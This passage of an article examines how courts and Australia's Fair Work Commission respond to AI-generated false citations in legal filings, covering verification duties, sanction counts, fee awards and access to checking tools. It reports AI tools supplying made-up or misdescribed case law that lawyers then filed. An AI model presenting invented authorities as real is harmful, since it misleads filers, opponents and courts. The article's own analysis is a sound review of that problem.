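Both rules apply to people without lawyers. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026) makes the confirmation part of every signature. A signer also represents, "to the best of the signer's knowledge", that the document has good grounds. The new clause about authorities lacks that qualification, so an honest mistake could apparently breach it, though the court may choose not to impose a penalty. The clause does not explicitly require an authority to support the claim it is cited for, so a court would have to treat a misdescribed case as inaccurately cited or rely on the older requirement of good grounds.

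The Fair Work Commission, which decides workplace disputes, is more explicit. In the sample wording of its *Exposure draft* (March 2026), the Commission tells applicants to confirm that facts and evidence exist, that authorities support the legal positions attributed to them, and that quotations are correct. The wording could serve as a short checklist for almost any filer.

Under the Fair Work Commission's final guidance, a person must verify AI output, and a filer cannot use another AI tool to do it, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026). This would rule out the three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* as verification. The guidance does not appear to forbid running an AI checker first, as long as a person then verifies the output. Professional representatives must also link to every case they cite, which makes the Commission's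 own check much quicker.

The disclosure rule helps the Commission see how much AI use it faces, and Hall & Wilcox report that an honest disclosure does not affect how the Commission judges a document's merits. Florida's approach avoids disputes about who or what wrote a passage. The duty to verify matters more than disclosure for detecting unsound arguments, because errors copied from an old brief need the same check as errors made by AI.

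### Sanctions, better tools and access

Sanctions have not stopped the errors. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) counts more than 225 federal cases in the first quarter of 2026, and the judge in the Illinois case wrote that earlier penalties had not "stemmed the tide". Charlotin's quarterly counts have since fallen, which he attributes largely to better models and tools. Penalties also became more severe over the same period, so the counts cannot show how much of the decline is due to each.

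Small fines give lawyers little financial reason to check. In October 2026, Failla approved a rate of $575 an hour for the lawyer who had exposed the false citations in *Flycatcher*. At that rate, the $1,000 fine in Louisiana would cover less than two hours of work. Checking 60 cases at ten minutes each would take ten hours and cost $5,750. Damage to their reputation may deter lawyers more than the fine. The Illinois judge decided that the partner who had used ChatGPT needed no further financial penalty, partly because she had already lost her job and received national press coverage.

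Severe sanctions can also harm the wrong person. The client in *Flycatcher* lost by default, and the defendant in *Farris* had to wait for a new lawyer and new briefs. Making the lawyer pay the opponent's costs avoids some of this harm. Failla awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had found the errors, reasoning that courts depend on lawyers to report them. The award gives opposing lawyers a reason to look for errors, but it does nothing when the opponent has no lawyer.

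Some lawyers already had access to research tools, so better tools would not have helped everyone. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* admitted that he could use legal research services through a bar library, and the lawyer in *Farris* was using a Westlaw product. Penalties make sense for people who could have checked and did not.

Some people cannot afford a citator to check the law that an AI system cites. The Fair Work Commission's workload rose by more than 70% over three years, which it attributes mainly to growing AI use by potential litigants. About 40% of the applicants in its survey had used generative AI, and many of them have no professional training in checking law. The Commission has published suggested prompts, and research it commissioned recommends that it consider an AI tool of its own.

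Courts could help more directly by running a citation lookup when a person files a document and giving that person a list of the citations the lookup cannot match. The person could then correct any mistakes before the opponent or the judge spends time on them. Many of the flagged citations would be genuine, as the calculation above shows, so the court should ask for a copy of the cited decision before it considers a penalty.
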